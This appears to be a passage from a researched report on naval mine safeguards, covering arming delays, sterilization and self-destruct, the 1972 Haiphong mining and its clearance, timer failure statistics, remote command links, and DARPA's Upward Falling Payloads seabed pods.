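A timer can protect neutral ships without relying on the weapon to recognise them. In the earlier example of a weapon with one torpedo and a 180-day window, cutting the window to 90 days with no change to the classifier lowers the chance of a wrong shot from 30 to 23 percent, but it also lowers the chance of hitting an enemy submarine from 61 to 47 percent. The protection depends on the timer working.

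### Transport and the arming delay

Designers put a physical break between a mine's small, sensitive detonator and its large main charge so that a fall or an electrical fault in transit doesn't set off the main charge. The break closes only under conditions that occur when the mine is laid, such as release from an aircraft followed by the pressure of deep water. Requiring two unrelated conditions means that one accident can't produce both. The mine is a dud if the mechanism sticks, and it endangers the crew carrying it if the break closes too early.

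After the mine is laid, the arming delay protects the minelayer and can give other ships time to leave. Lieutenant McCoy, a US Navy mine clearance officer, points out in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975) that an unarmed mine also doesn't react to a minesweeper, so it can arm after the sweepers have finished. The American Mark 52 had delays from one hour to 90 days, according to Military Periscope. The National Research Council lists a Brazilian mine, the MCF-100, that planners can program to lie inert for a fixed period before it releases itself and anchors at its working depth.

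If a mine's delay timer stops, the mine stays unarmed. Ships can pass safely, but the owner has a gap in the field and probably doesn't know about it. A timer that runs fast is more dangerous, because the mine arms while ships are still relying on the promised delay. A government that announces a three-day delay is therefore also promising that none of its timers will run fast.

### How a mine's working life ends

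During the arming window, even a mine that works properly can hit one of its owner's ships. In 1972 the American destroyer *Warrington* set off American mines and was a "constructive loss", meaning not worth repairing, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 074*. If a sensor fails during this period, the mine becomes harmless, but a false signal can fire it early, as apparently happened when a solar storm set off mines in August 1972.

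The sterilizer has to work at the end of the window, after months in salt water. In the simplest arrangement, the mine stays armed until the sterilizer acts, so if the clock stops, the mine remains live past its date. Designers can instead make the firing circuit depend on something that runs out by itself. Most faults then disable the mine early, which reduces the danger to shipping but makes the minefield less reliable for a navy that depends on it.

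An influence mine needs power to sense a ship and to fire, so a flat battery makes it harmless even if the sterilizer has failed. But it is hard to predict when the battery will go flat, because that depends on temperature, age, and how often passing traffic wakes the electronics. A weak battery may also make the sensors behave erratically before it goes flat. This is a good reason for the American practice of sterilizing a mine when its battery is low but still has enough power to do it.

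Many contact mines have no such safeguard. Navies still use various forms of the Hertz horn, which dates from 1866 and contains a glass tube of chemical solution. When a hull breaks the tube, the solution completes the circuit that fires the mine. Waiting does not drain this kind of battery, so the mine can stay dangerous for decades.

Some mines flood themselves instead. A valve opens and lets in seawater, which ruins the electronics and makes a moored mine lose its buoyancy and sink. If the valve jams, the mine stays at its working depth and remains live unless another control has disabled it. Even when flooding works, the explosive remains in the mine.

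Self-destruction is the only one of these methods that gets rid of the charge. It also stops an enemy from recovering and studying the mine. But it can injure anyone nearby at the preset moment, even when it works as designed. If it fails because the clock has stopped, the mine may still be able to sink a ship, which it can't do if the detonator is broken.

### Why an expired mine still needs clearing

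A sterilized mine is explosive waste. An expired CAPTOR, for example, would still hold a fueled torpedo with a warhead that the VP-4 Association lists at 98 pounds (44.5 kilograms). Large bottom mines contain at least ten times as much explosive.

A sterilized mine also looks the same as before, because sterilization changes a circuit inside the case, which neither sonar nor a diver's lamp can show. A mine that doesn't react when a sweep passes over it may be sterilized, or its arming delay or ship count may not have run out. The National Research Council notes that crews have to hunt and classify even dummies, such as empty barrels, to make sure they are not live mines. A sterilized mine takes at least as much work, because closer inspection shows that it is a mine.

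Sterilization therefore helps a merchant captain much more than a clearance crew, which saves time only if it knows the expiry dates and trusts the timers.

### Haiphong, May 1972

The mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, tested nearly all of these controls. In spring 1972 North Vietnam was invading the South with weapons that arrived largely by sea, and President Nixon ordered the Navy to mine the ports. Navy Times' *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong harbor* (2020) describes how a petty officer named Gill was ordered to assemble about three dozen Mark 52 mines in "Alpha condition", meaning live. Orders for live mines were so rare that he asked his superiors whether they were sure. They gave him written settings, which included a three-day arming delay, and he worked for about 44 hours straight. He learned where the mines were going only when the captain announced that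 Nixon had been on television.

On the morning of 9 May 1972, nine aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* laid 36 mines in about two minutes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's history *H-070-1*. It lists 12 Mark 52s in the inner channel and 24 Mark 36 Destructors in the outer channel, but notes that in other accounts all 36 were Mark 52s. It was still the evening of 8 May in Washington, where Nixon was telling the country live that ships in Haiphong had three days to leave.

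Five of the 37 foreign ships in the port left, one British and four Soviet. Sources differ on how many stayed. AP (1972) listed 31 by flag a few days later, while Navy histories usually give 27. The lower figure may be a count of the communist countries' ships in port before the deadline, which later writers mistook for the number trapped. AP's list includes 23 ships from communist countries, and adding the four Soviet ships that had left makes 27.

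The arming delay worked as intended, since no ship appears to have hit a mine during the three days, but most of the ships stayed. The Pentagon believed the five that left had already unloaded. The others may have stayed because three days was too short to unload or because their governments wanted them to, but the reason is unclear from the published accounts.

Three of the 36 mines, or 8 percent, failed to arm, a failure that is safe for shipping. The Navy's accounts of Haiphong give no other failure rate for these controls. This rate can't be used to estimate how often the mechanisms that end a mine's life fail, because arming and expiry may depend on different parts.

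The mines were due to deactivate after 180 days, in early November 1972. The war was still going on, so aircraft reseeded the field. By the last mission, on 16 January 1973, the Navy had laid 108 Mark 52s and at least 11,603 Destructors in North Vietnam's ports, rivers and coastal waters.

### Operation End Sweep

The staff who planned the minelaying also planned the clearance. They knew that a treaty would require the United States to remove the threat afterwards. The U.S. Navy's *Damn the Torpedoes*, a history of American mine clearance, explains that the planners chose types of mine that could be cleared by magnetic sweeping alone. They set the great majority to self-destruct and the rest to go inert.

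The ceasefire protocol that American and North Vietnamese officials signed on 27 January 1973 committed the United States to removing, deactivating or destroying the mines. Four minesweepers began work off Haiphong on 6 February, and helicopters towing magnetic sweeps joined them on 27 February. Trained pilots and equipment were scarce, so the task force planned to sweep areas where the mines had already expired. Crews made only a few passes as a check if every mine in an area had expired, and planned a more thorough sweep if they weren't sure.

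As a result, the sweepers were mostly looking for live mines where there should have been none. Nixon suspended the work after one day of helicopter sweeping because of delays in releasing American prisoners. When it resumed on 6 March, nothing exploded for three days, and the press in both countries remarked on it. On 9 March one mine exploded, and a helicopter's camera filmed it. It is believed to be the only mine that End Sweep detonated.

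That was 41 days after the ceasefire, and the mine could still have sunk a ship. The Navy's history doesn't give the mine's expiry date, so the explosion could mean that its timer had failed or that a working timer hadn't run out yet.

In April the Navy sent the *Washtenaw County*, a former landing ship, up the channel to show that the channel was safe. The Navy had filled the ship with polyurethane foam and padded it to protect its six volunteers, who all stayed on deck. It made eight passages, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, before Washington suspended the operation again over ceasefire violations.

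The timers kept running during the suspension. When the two governments agreed on 13 June to restart the sweeping, every mine was past its latest sterilization date, and the American negotiators could easily promise to finish by mid-July. The Navy must have given the last mines less time than the first ones, because a mine laid on 16 January with a 180-day life would have lasted until 15 July.

The task force left on 18 July. The clearance had cost nearly $21 million, including two lost helicopters, more than double the cost of laying the mines. Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, who commanded the task force, concluded that the Navy had largely achieved the purpose of the sweeping when it set the mines' self-destruct times, before laying them. McCoy, the main technical adviser in talks with the North Vietnamese, agreed. He wrote that without self-destruction and sterilization, and with longer-lasting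 batteries, the operation would have taken years and needed hundreds of passes over each field.

In the U.S. Naval Institute article, McCoy also states that all the mines had self-destructed or sterilized by the end. The sweeping could not prove that, because a sterilized mine, a mine that never armed and a live mine just outside the sweep's reach would all fail to explode. The single explosion is good evidence that few live mines remained in the channels the task force swept. It is much weaker evidence about the rivers and ferry crossings, where the Navy had also dropped mines but published accounts describe little American sweeping.

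### What the Second World War adds

The United States had already used sterilizers, which made a mine powerless after a limited time, against Japan. In October 1945 an American officer, Commander T. H. Moorer, questioned Commander Saburo Tadenuma, who had been responsible for sweeping Japan's Inland Sea. In the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav No. 54* (1945), Tadenuma calls the sterilizer "excellent for the purpose of advancing operations" and regrets that not all the mines off Japan had one. By 1972 Moorer was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and he told the Navy to get the Haiphong plan ready.

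Tadenuma praises the military idea that an attacker can close a harbour and later use it, but he doesn't report how many sterilizers worked or failed. No figures for wartime sterilizers appear to be public.

Mines from that war still turn up. A list in Far Outliers' *World War Two Naval Mines in Japanese Waters as of 2015* (2015), taken from a Japanese naval museum, records one in the Shimonoseki Straits in 2014 and another in 2015. StrategyPage (2013) describes an American Mark 25 with 545 kilograms of explosive that sent up a column of water 100 metres high when the Japanese navy destroyed it. A mine whose sterilizer worked in 1945 would still explode just as violently when a disposal team set off a charge beside it, so these finds show how long the explosive lasts but not whether the sterilizers worked.

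### How reliable the timers have to be

A small failure rate can still leave live mines in a large field. Let p be the chance that one mine stays live past its date and n the number of mines. The expected number of live mines is n × p. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

P(at least one live mine) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 timers has a 1 percent chance of failing, the owner can expect ten live mines, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1 percent, the owner can expect one live mine, and the chance of at least one is still 63 percent. To be 95 percent sure of having none, the owner needs a failure rate of about 0.005 percent, or one mine in 20,000.

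The table applies the same formula to the 188 Hammerheads in the latest large order and to the 11,711 mines of the 1972–73 campaign. All the failure rates are hypothetical.

| Chance of at least one live mine | 1% fail | 0.1% fail | 0.005% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 mines | 85% | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 mines | almost certain | 63% | 5% |
| 11,711 mines | almost certain | almost certain | 44% |

A navy would struggle to demonstrate the lowest of these rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.005 percent of timers fail, it would have to run about 60,000 of them to full term without a failure. Accelerated laboratory tests can help only if they reproduce the effects of months on the seabed on the timers' parts.

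Combining two controls is more practical. If 1 percent of sterilizers fail, and the battery then fails to go flat on schedule in 1 percent of those mines, 0.01 percent of all the mines stay live. The chance that at least one mine in a field of 1,000 stays live drops to about 10 percent. This again assumes independent failures, but a sterilizer and a battery in the same casing share wiring, seals and exposure to seawater, so their failures may be linked.

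It is just as doubtful that mines fail independently, since a factory makes timers in batches and one programming error can affect them all. Suppose a shared defect has a 0.1 percent chance of disabling all 1,000 timers, and the timers otherwise never fail. The expected number of live mines is still one, but the chance of having any falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, and in that rare case the whole field stays live. Real fields probably have both independent and shared failures, so a sweep that finds one live mine should make everyone less confident that the rest are inert.

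### Choosing the window

Planners set the timer before they know when the war will end, so even a timer that works perfectly can expire at the wrong time. The barrier may lapse while the enemy is still using the route, or the mines may still be active after the war ends.

Suppose a war lasts 90 days on average and is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted. With a 30-day window, there is a 72 percent chance that the field expires before the war ends, but it stays live for less than five days afterward on average. With a 180-day window, the chance of expiring early falls to 14 percent, and the average time live after the war rises to 102 days.

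Instead of relying on one long window, a navy can lay short-lived mines repeatedly. If it lays a new field every 30 days until the war ends, the barrier never lapses, and the last mines expire about 16 days after the peace on average. But the navy then has to lay three or four fields instead of one, which means more timers that can fail and sends crews or vehicles back into dangerous water each time. Aircraft could make repeated trips to Haiphong, where the minefield was public knowledge. Each return to a secret deep-water field of expensive encapsulated torpedoes risks revealing it, so planners have a strong incentive to choose one long window.

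The Haiphong minefield had both problems within a year. The first mines were due to expire almost three months before the ceasefire, and some of their replacements seem to have lasted well beyond it.

An early ceasefire is the hardest case because a timer measures only elapsed time. The owner can warn shipping, publish the mines' positions, send sweepers or wait, but warning shipping or publishing positions reveals a minefield it may have wanted to keep secret. Only a command that reaches the mine under water could change its expiry date.

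## Arming and disarming a minefield from a distance

### Wires to the shore

People on land have fired mines by electric cable since the nineteenth century. In 1842 the American inventor Samuel Colt blew up an old schooner in the Potomac River from a station five miles away. From about 1900 to 1947 the US Army defended American harbours with controlled mines, each in a precisely charted position. Observers ashore tracked approaching ships, and when a ship came near a mine, operators could fire that mine or a whole group.

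Unlike a mine's sensors, the operators of cable-controlled mines could recognise a flag, signal to the ship, or hear by telephone that the war had ended. The cable made no noise and did not depend on conditions in the water. In the simplest systems the firing current came from the shore, so a mine with a broken cable was useless to the defenders but could not go off and endanger passing ships.

The system needed a lot of people and equipment. The US Army needed special ships, called mine planters, to lay the mines, and permanent stations to operate them. In the 1880s Britain had too few regular engineers for its harbour mines and turned to part-time volunteers. Fog or darkness could hide a target from the observers, and they could not see a submerged submarine. The cable also kept the mines near a friendly coast, so cable control was useless for blocking an enemy port or a deep strait.

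### How a wireless command works

The sender composes a short message containing the command, the group of mines it applies to, and a code to show that it is genuine. A transmitter on a ship, submarine or buoy turns the message into a pattern of sounds or magnetic signals. A low-power circuit in each mine switches on the main receiver when it detects the opening pattern. The receiver then decodes the message and checks the code.

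If the code is valid, the mine changes state. *Underwater intelligence gathering weapon system*, a US Navy patent filed in 1999, describes commands that can switch the target detection device on or off, or replace the program that controls the mine. The mine can then acknowledge the command and report whether it is armed. The owner could turn the mine off to let friendly ships pass.

A sender who hears no reply can't tell what happened. The command may not have arrived, the mine may have rejected it, or the mine may have obeyed but its reply was lost. The mine's receiver may also be dead while the mine can still fire.

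Mine disposal teams already use acoustic commands at short range. Defense Advancement's *Forcys partners to deliver remote autonomous mine countermeasures* describes a robot that places a charge beside a mine and retreats about a kilometre. One acoustic command then arms the charge and a second detonates it, so a single false command should not cause an explosion. The charge has to receive commands only during the job, but a naval mine may need to receive its first command after months on the seabed.

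### Sound and magnetism compared

Sound reaches further, but how far depends on the water. The U.S. Navy's *Shallow Water Communications for Mine Warfare* (2016), a call for proposals from small companies, asked for a reliable two-way link over at least 1,000 metres. The distance is modest because waves, bubbles and wind near the coast add noise and weaken the signal. A louder transmitter helps but uses more power.

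One-way messages might travel much further. In *Long-Range Acoustic Communications System* (2023), the U.S. Navy asked for ranges of 100 kilometres in shallow water and up to 200 kilometres where the water deepens. The system was for uncrewed vehicles, although the Navy suggested it could also serve seabed equipment. The Navy wanted it to send up to 125 bytes every 12 hours, with shorter messages as needed, and noted that no company sold such a system for use entirely under water.

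A magneto-inductive link uses a coil to create a changing magnetic field, which an antenna in the mine picks up. Echoes and bubbles hardly affect it. Ziu's University of Padua thesis describes the channel as almost free of multipath, which is interference between copies of a signal that arrive by different routes. It also describes the range as strongly limited. Near the coil, the field weakens with the cube of distance, and conducting seawater absorbs some of what remains.

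The patent uses frequencies up to about 4,000 hertz. At 4,000 hertz, seawater alone reduces the field to about 37 percent of its strength every four metres, so almost nothing remains after 100 metres. At 10 hertz, the same reduction happens over about 80 metres, but the data rate is very low. At one bit per second, a 20-byte command would take nearly three minutes to send.

The patent nevertheless gives a range of up to about 50 nautical miles, or 93 kilometres. That is hard to believe for a signal travelling through seawater, although in shallow water some of it can rise to the surface, travel through the air and come down again. The U.S. Navy was more cautious in a 2016 call for proposals, noting that signal loss made it difficult to achieve the two-way transmission it wanted over 1,000 metres. John Sojdehei, a technical contact for the call, had written a report on a demonstration of the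 method in 2000, so the caution probably reflects experience. More recently, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Norwegian company Havguard sent data magnetically through Arctic sea ice, according to Electronics For You's *Magnetic Modem Enables Arctic Communication*. Sea ice is usually only a few metres thick, so this test is little evidence that the method could control a distant minefield.

For simple commands, range matters more than data rate. The U.S. Navy's *Low Probability of Detection Acoustic Communication* (2016) called for hundreds of bits per second over 1 to 10 kilometres. Even at 100 bits per second, a 20-byte command takes less than two seconds to send. Magnetic links have carried thousands of symbols per second in the laboratory, but only over short distances.

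Listening for months uses more battery energy than receiving one command. The long-range system was budgeted 200 watts to transmit and 10 watts to receive. The U.S. Navy's *NAVSEA Open Topic for Modular Mine Warfare Components* (2025) specifies a battery module of at least 250 watt-hours for future mines. A 10-watt receiver would drain a 250-watt-hour battery in 25 hours. If the receiver ran for five minutes twice a day, the battery would last 150 days with nothing left for the sensors, and an urgent order could wait almost 12 hours. A wake-up circuit drawing 0.01 watts could listen continuously for 180 days on about 43 watt-hours.

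Both acoustic and magnetic links can reveal the minefield. The U.S. Navy describes commercial acoustic modems as fairly loud and easy to recognise, and suggests making the signal very faint or disguising it. A narrow beam would also help, but even the narrowest planned for the 2023 system, at 5 degrees, would be nearly 9 kilometres wide at a distance of 100 kilometres. Eavesdroppers would have to come much closer to detect a magnetic signal, but the owner's transmitter would also have to be much closer to the mines, which might be in enemy waters.

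### Remote control in practice

American advisers have recommended remotely controlled mines for decades. In 1997 a National Research Council panel expected that by 2035 navies would be able to remotely switch whole minefields on and off and adjust them. The panel considered this achievable with the technology of the time, and argued that navies should lay mines only if they had enough control to limit harm to third parties. In a 2001 study, the Council called remote control "critical for dealing with issues of policy and legality". The Navy's published plan at the time included remote control, but the Navy had not budgeted for it.

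The Navy later planned a one-way link for the Quickstrike Mk 65. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists three commands: arm, sterilize and self-destruct. Crews could lay the mines before a war and arm them only if necessary. The difference between laying and arming also matters under the peacetime rules for mines. But no listed command switches a mine off temporarily, so to let a hospital ship through an armed field, the owner would have had to permanently disable or destroy some of the mines. Without a reply from the mine, the owner could confirm only self-destruction, by listening for the explosion.

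Development was due to run from 2011 to 2013 and production from 2014 to 2015, but in January 2016 the U.S. Navy was still asking small companies for a suitable two-way link. The Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) reports a successful demonstration of a remotely controlled minefield in the water during fiscal year 2016, but gives no range, error rate or number of mines. By then the Navy was developing remote control for the Clandestine Delivered Mine, with tests planned until 2021, and studying the link's cybersecurity.

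It is unclear whether any American mine with a working remote control has entered service. HigherGov's summary of the 2026 mine budget does not mention remote control for Quickstrike, but it includes "Multi-Mission Buoys" for the Clandestine Delivered Mine. The summary doesn't explain what these buoys do, though a buoy could receive radio orders and relay them underwater. The U.S. Navy's 2025 call for mine components has no separate communications module, but it requires the arming device to process "command signals", which could come from outside the mine or from its own computer.

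Chinese mines may have had remote control for longer. The owner of an EM-53, a bottom mine, can reportedly switch it off with coded sounds to let friendly ships pass, then switch it on again. According to Military Periscope's *EM-57 remote-controlled mine*, a submarine can activate the EM-57 from up to 30 kilometres away. Neither claim comes with test results, and it is unclear whether either mine can confirm an order. Denmark's MTP-19 still uses a cable, which avoids the problem of wireless control.

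A network of relays could extend a short-range link. *Forward…from the Seaweb* (Strachan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a US Navy research centre asked for software, called NEREUS, that would let underwater vehicles, sensors and other nodes pass messages to one another using existing acoustic modems. The outcome of the request is unclear. If a command had to pass through ten relays and each passed it on 95 percent of the time, it would arrive only about 60 percent of the time. Alternative routes and repeated messages would raise that figure, but would also give an enemy more transmissions to detect.

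### When the command fails

A controllable mine needs a default state, either armed or safe, for when no valid command arrives. The choice largely determines who is at risk when the link fails.

| Failure | Armed unless told otherwise | Safe unless told otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Command missed | The mine stays live after a disarm order, endangering passing ships | The mine stays inert after an arming order, and the owner loses protection |
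| False command accepted | The mine switches off, and the owner loses protection | The mine becomes live, endangering passing ships |
| Receiver dead | Nobody can disarm the mine, so passing ships are at risk until it expires | Nobody can arm the mine, and the owner loses protection |
| No confirmation | The owner may declare the area safe too early, endangering ships and clearance crews | The owner may rely on a barrier that isn't there, endangering its own forces |

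Keeping mines safe by default protects neutral shipping in most of these cases, but it makes a false command more dangerous. The protection can also end once the owner arms a mine, because the mine may stay live if its receiver later fails.

If mines default to safe when the link fails, their owner has a strong reason to buy a better link, because an unreliable one may leave it with no minefield when it needs one. The owner also decides how much to spend on the link when mines default to armed, but other countries' ships then bear much of the risk if it fails.

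Repeating a command can reach mines that missed it earlier, but not mines with dead receivers. Suppose a navy tries to disarm 188 mines, 2 percent of the receivers are dead, and each working receiver picks up a given transmission 90 percent of the time. About 22 mines stay live after the first transmission. After three, if the misses are independent, only about four do, and those are the ones with dead receivers.

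Replies would make the four live mines easier to find. If each disarmed mine sends one reply and 90 percent of the replies arrive, clearance crews will hear nothing from about 22 mines, including the four live ones. They could concentrate on those 22. With a one-way link, they would have to treat all 188 mines as possibly live.

The U.S. Navy estimated in 2016 that remote termination could save up to $100,000 per mine over its lifetime, mainly in clearance. Sweeping North Vietnam's waters in 1973 cost much less, about $1,800 for each mine laid, or roughly $10,000 in 2016 prices, but timers had already disabled most of those mines and the sweepers did not have to find each one. The saving depends partly on how much clearance crews trust the mines' replies.

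### Proving who sent the command

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a signal to a mine, so each order must carry evidence that it came from the mine's owner, usually a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The valid code must change from one order to the next, or an enemy could record a real order and replay it. In its 2016 call, the U.S. Navy asked for standard encryption to prevent this kind of deception. The code also makes it unlikely that noise will pass as a valid order, since a random 32-bit code would match the right one only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

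Authentication stops an enemy from switching off the owner's barrier when the mines are armed by default, and stops anyone but the owner from making them dangerous to shipping when they are safe by default.

Strict authentication can also stop the owner from disarming a mine. If a naval headquarters loses its keys, or a fault corrupts the mine's copy, the mine will reject a real disarm order. The safest armed mine for neutral ships would accept a disarm order from anyone, but no navy would want such a mine.

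A navy may therefore prefer a mine with no receiver, which can't accept a false command, needs no power for listening, and holds no command keys that an enemy could extract after recovering it. Giving each mine its own key would limit the damage from one recovery, but a single order to 188 mines might then need 188 separate codes. A navy could reasonably decide that a timer is enough for a short-lived field in open war, but having no way to end the danger early is a much greater drawback for a field that may stay armed for six months.

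### One order to disarm or repeated orders to stay armed

An owner can leave a mine armed and send one order to disarm it when the war ends. Alternatively, the mine can disarm itself unless it regularly receives an order to stay armed. With the second method, a mine whose receiver fails soon disarms itself, provided that the circuit timing the gap between orders still works.

The mine has to tolerate some missed signals. Suppose the owner sends one a day and the mine has a 90 percent chance of receiving each. If a single miss switched it off, the mine would have a 4 percent chance of staying armed for 30 days. If it switched off only after five misses in a row, and the misses were independent, the chance of an accidental shutdown in 180 days would be about 0.2 percent. The mine would then stay armed for about five days after the owner stopped transmitting.

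However, missed signals are unlikely to be independent. A week-long storm could prevent every mine from receiving the signal, and the whole barrier would switch off. Losing the transmitter would have the same effect, perhaps in the middle of a battle. If the shutdown is temporary, a later signal can restore the field, but clearance crews can't treat a mine that might rearm as permanently safe. A permanent shutdown is better for them, but one long storm could then disable the whole field for good.

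Repeated signals are also harder to keep secret. If an enemy has a 1 percent chance of detecting each transmission, a single disarm order will probably go unnoticed, but the chance of at least one detection over 180 daily signals is 84 percent. Weekly signals would reduce it to 23 percent, but a mine that tolerated three misses in a row could stay live for about three weeks after the last signal. If the link reached only a kilometre, the owner would also have to send a vessel to the field for each signal or leave a transmitter there. A long-range link would be more practical, both for mines and for deep-sea pods that wait for a command.

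For long-dwell weapons, the stay-armed signal protects neutral ships better, because after a ceasefire the field becomes safe even if the owner can no longer reach it. The owner can still send a disarm order to shorten the wait, and a timer can limit the danger if the stay-armed circuit fails. But the Navy's published plans describe orders to switch mines on or off and do not mention a stay-armed signal.

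## Seabed pods that wait for a command: DARPA's Upward Falling Payloads

In January 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the American military, announced a programme called Upward Falling Payloads (UFP). The Navy would sink containers to the deep-ocean floor, leave them for years, and send a signal when it wanted their contents. A container would then float up and launch its contents at the surface. It would do nothing until the signal arrived, like a mine that stays safe unless it receives a command to arm. DARPA said the containers would carry no weapons.

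Small drones and sensors were getting cheaper and better, but most couldn't cross an ocean on their own power. DARPA's announcement *Falling Up* (2013) proposes solving this by putting them in place long before anyone needs them. The Navy could already place equipment on the seabed, but it used submarines, which DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker, called "capable but fairly expensive" in Washington Business Journal's *From undersea drones to $1M satellite launches* (2015).

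The deep ocean is a good hiding place because nearly half of it is more than four kilometres down. An opponent would probably have to spend much more to find and lift a pod than the Navy had spent to make and drop it. Working pods come up when called, so the Navy would only ever need to fetch broken ones, but reaching those would be as expensive for the Navy as for anyone else.

### Payload, riser and trigger

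DARPA's web page *Upward Falling Payloads* divides the system into three parts. The payload does the useful work once it reaches the surface. The riser is the container that protects the payload, carries it up and launches it. The communications equipment picks up a distant command and triggers the riser. DARPA required the system to survive for years under extreme pressure, respond reliably to a command from far away, and rise and launch quickly.

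At a depth of six kilometres, the pressure is about 600 times that of the atmosphere. The riser had to keep its interior at ordinary surface pressure so that the payload could be a fairly normal drone. Programme manager Jeffrey Krolik said in *Falling Up From the Ocean Floor*, published in January 2016 by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, that the pods couldn't be "some rusty bucket of bolts" after five years. He also said that no marine life at those depths would interfere with them. That is an exaggeration, since animals live even in the deepest trenches, but much less grows on equipment there than near the surface.

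The receiver has to listen for all those years on a battery. A wake-up circuit drawing 0.01 watts would use about 440 watt-hours in five years, less than the energy in two of the battery modules the Navy specified in 2025 for future mines. Reliability is a harder problem. If 5 percent of pods failed each year, only 77 percent would respond after five years, and the Navy wouldn't know which had failed unless it called them up or built them to reply. DARPA expected to tolerate such losses because no single pod would matter much.

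DARPA has not published the pods' ascent speed. At an assumed two metres per second, a pod four kilometres down would take about 33 minutes to surface. It would surface before a ship travelling at 20 knots could arrive from more than about 20 kilometres away.

### What DARPA built and tested

In the first phase, DARPA funded more than ten studies of long-range communication, pressure containers and ways to launch a payload. Andy Coon, then the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads Advances Deep-Sea Payload Technology* (2014) that some of the approaches were "more exotic than others".

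Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Sparton and Global Aerospace Corporation worked on hardware in the second phase. Global Aerospace was developing a node to launch a payload from more than six kilometres down. The smallest of three kinds of pod was about five feet tall, and the largest was 15 feet tall and six feet wide. The payloads were two drones of different sizes and a lighter-than-air kite with a towed body. According to Krolik, the payloads would take pictures, find things on the surface, or restore communications if a network went down.

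AFCEA calls UFP a $22 million project, while Washington Business Journal gives a budget of $63 million over four years. The figures in DARPA's budget documents for Congress total about $50 million for fiscal years 2014 to 2017. The documents also show that DARPA requested exactly $22 million for 2016, so AFCEA's figure may be that year's request, mistaken for the total.

The same documents contain the only public results of the trials. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists plans for fiscal year 2016 that included launching a fully working payload from the deep ocean and launching a dummy payload after a period of dormancy. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) reports more modest achievements for that year.

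| DARPA's test | Achieved in fiscal year 2016 | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Survive for years under pressure | A full-scale riser spent a short time in the deep ocean | Survival for months or years |
| Respond reliably to a distant command | A long-range acoustic signal was strong enough to wake a node | The range, the failure rate, and any trial after long dormancy |
| Rise and launch quickly | A riser came up from the deep ocean when triggered, and a dummy payload launched from a riser at the surface | The time taken, and the launch of a working drone |

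These results make the basic idea look feasible. The hardest requirement was for everything to work after years without maintenance, and a short submergence is very weak evidence that it would. DARPA also lists the ascent and the launch as separate demonstrations, so the trials may never have run the whole sequence from command to launch.

Engineers also studied a way to trigger a riser from an existing undersea cable. Presumably the order would travel most of the way by cable and the last stretch as sound. This would avoid sending a loud signal across an ocean, but the pods would have to lie near a cable, where an opponent might look for them.

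The programme then wound down. For fiscal year 2017 DARPA planned only to finish analysing the acoustic test data, and it requested no money for 2018. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes UFP in the past tense and gives no final results. DARPA had planned to test complete systems at sea in a third phase, but no public record shows that it did. The programme's web page still lists it as being in the second phase.

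The budget documents also don't mention a handover to the Navy. The 2017 exhibit records plans to give the Navy another project, an uncrewed ship for tracking submarines, so DARPA could easily have listed a UFP handover there too. The Navy may have doubted the pods' reliability or had other uses for the money. It could also have continued the work in secret, but there is no public evidence for that.

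### Whether the pods were weapons

In its 2013 announcement, DARPA called UFP "specifically not a weapons program". Three years later, Krolik told AFCEA that the programme would put no weapons on the seabed. Ruling out all weapons went well beyond the requirements of the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there.

Journalists imagined more aggressive uses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to develop non-lethal weapons and sensors that pop up* (2013) describes a scenario in which laser strobes and radio jammers surface in the middle of a battle group. A week later the same outlet published Keller (2013), *DARPA envisions munitions that fall upward in the ocean*, although its text also describes the weapons as non-lethal. *U.S. to Test Seabed Resupply Systems by 2016* (2014), a Military.com article, describes the pods as holding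 anything "from supplies to weaponry".

DARPA's own wording encouraged some of this. Its announcement lists "disruption" and "deception" among the possible uses and seeks specialists in electronic warfare and anti-submarine warfare. Its budget documents mention "non-lethal effects". A device that jams a warship's radar kills nobody by itself, but it can help a missile get through, and many people would call it a weapon.

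Still, the payloads DARPA's contractors were developing in the second phase fit Krolik's description, and none of these articles cites a plan for a lethal one. UFP therefore appears not to have been a weapons programme, though it worked on a delivery method that a weapon could use. The riser would work much the same way with any payload, and the largest pod had room for a lightweight torpedo about nine feet long, like Hammerhead's.

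### What an armed payload would change

Noise or an enemy's signal could trigger a pod by mistake. If the pod held a camera drone, the Navy would lose the drone and reveal a hiding place, but if it held a weapon, the error could start an attack. Designers of an armed pod would need much stronger proof that a command was genuine, and probably a second order to arm the weapon after it surfaced. Each extra check can also fail after five years on the seabed.

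Abandoned pods would also become more dangerous. Explosives four kilometres down don't threaten shipping while they stay there, but a riser is buoyant, and if whatever holds it down corrodes, the pod will surface without a command. The drifting pod would be a hazard to navigation even if unarmed, and an armed one could be a live weapon unless a lock kept it inert until it received a valid command.

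Unlike an armed Hammerhead, a pod that waits for a command leaves a person to decide whether to activate it. An officer who knows about a ceasefire can withhold the command, and the pods also stay on the seabed if the link fails.

That decision covers only the release, and a target can move a long way before the payload is ready. Suppose an officer sees an enemy warship on a satellite image and sends an acoustic command to an armed pod from 500 kilometres away. The sound takes five and a half minutes to arrive, and the pod takes another 33 to rise. By then a ship moving at 15 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. The payload has to find it again, and a ferry may now be closer. If the payload is a homing weapon that attacks the first ship to pass its tests, a person chooses the time and area, but the weapon's software selects the ship. CAPTOR's torpedo had the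 same problem after leaving its container, though over minutes and a few kilometres.

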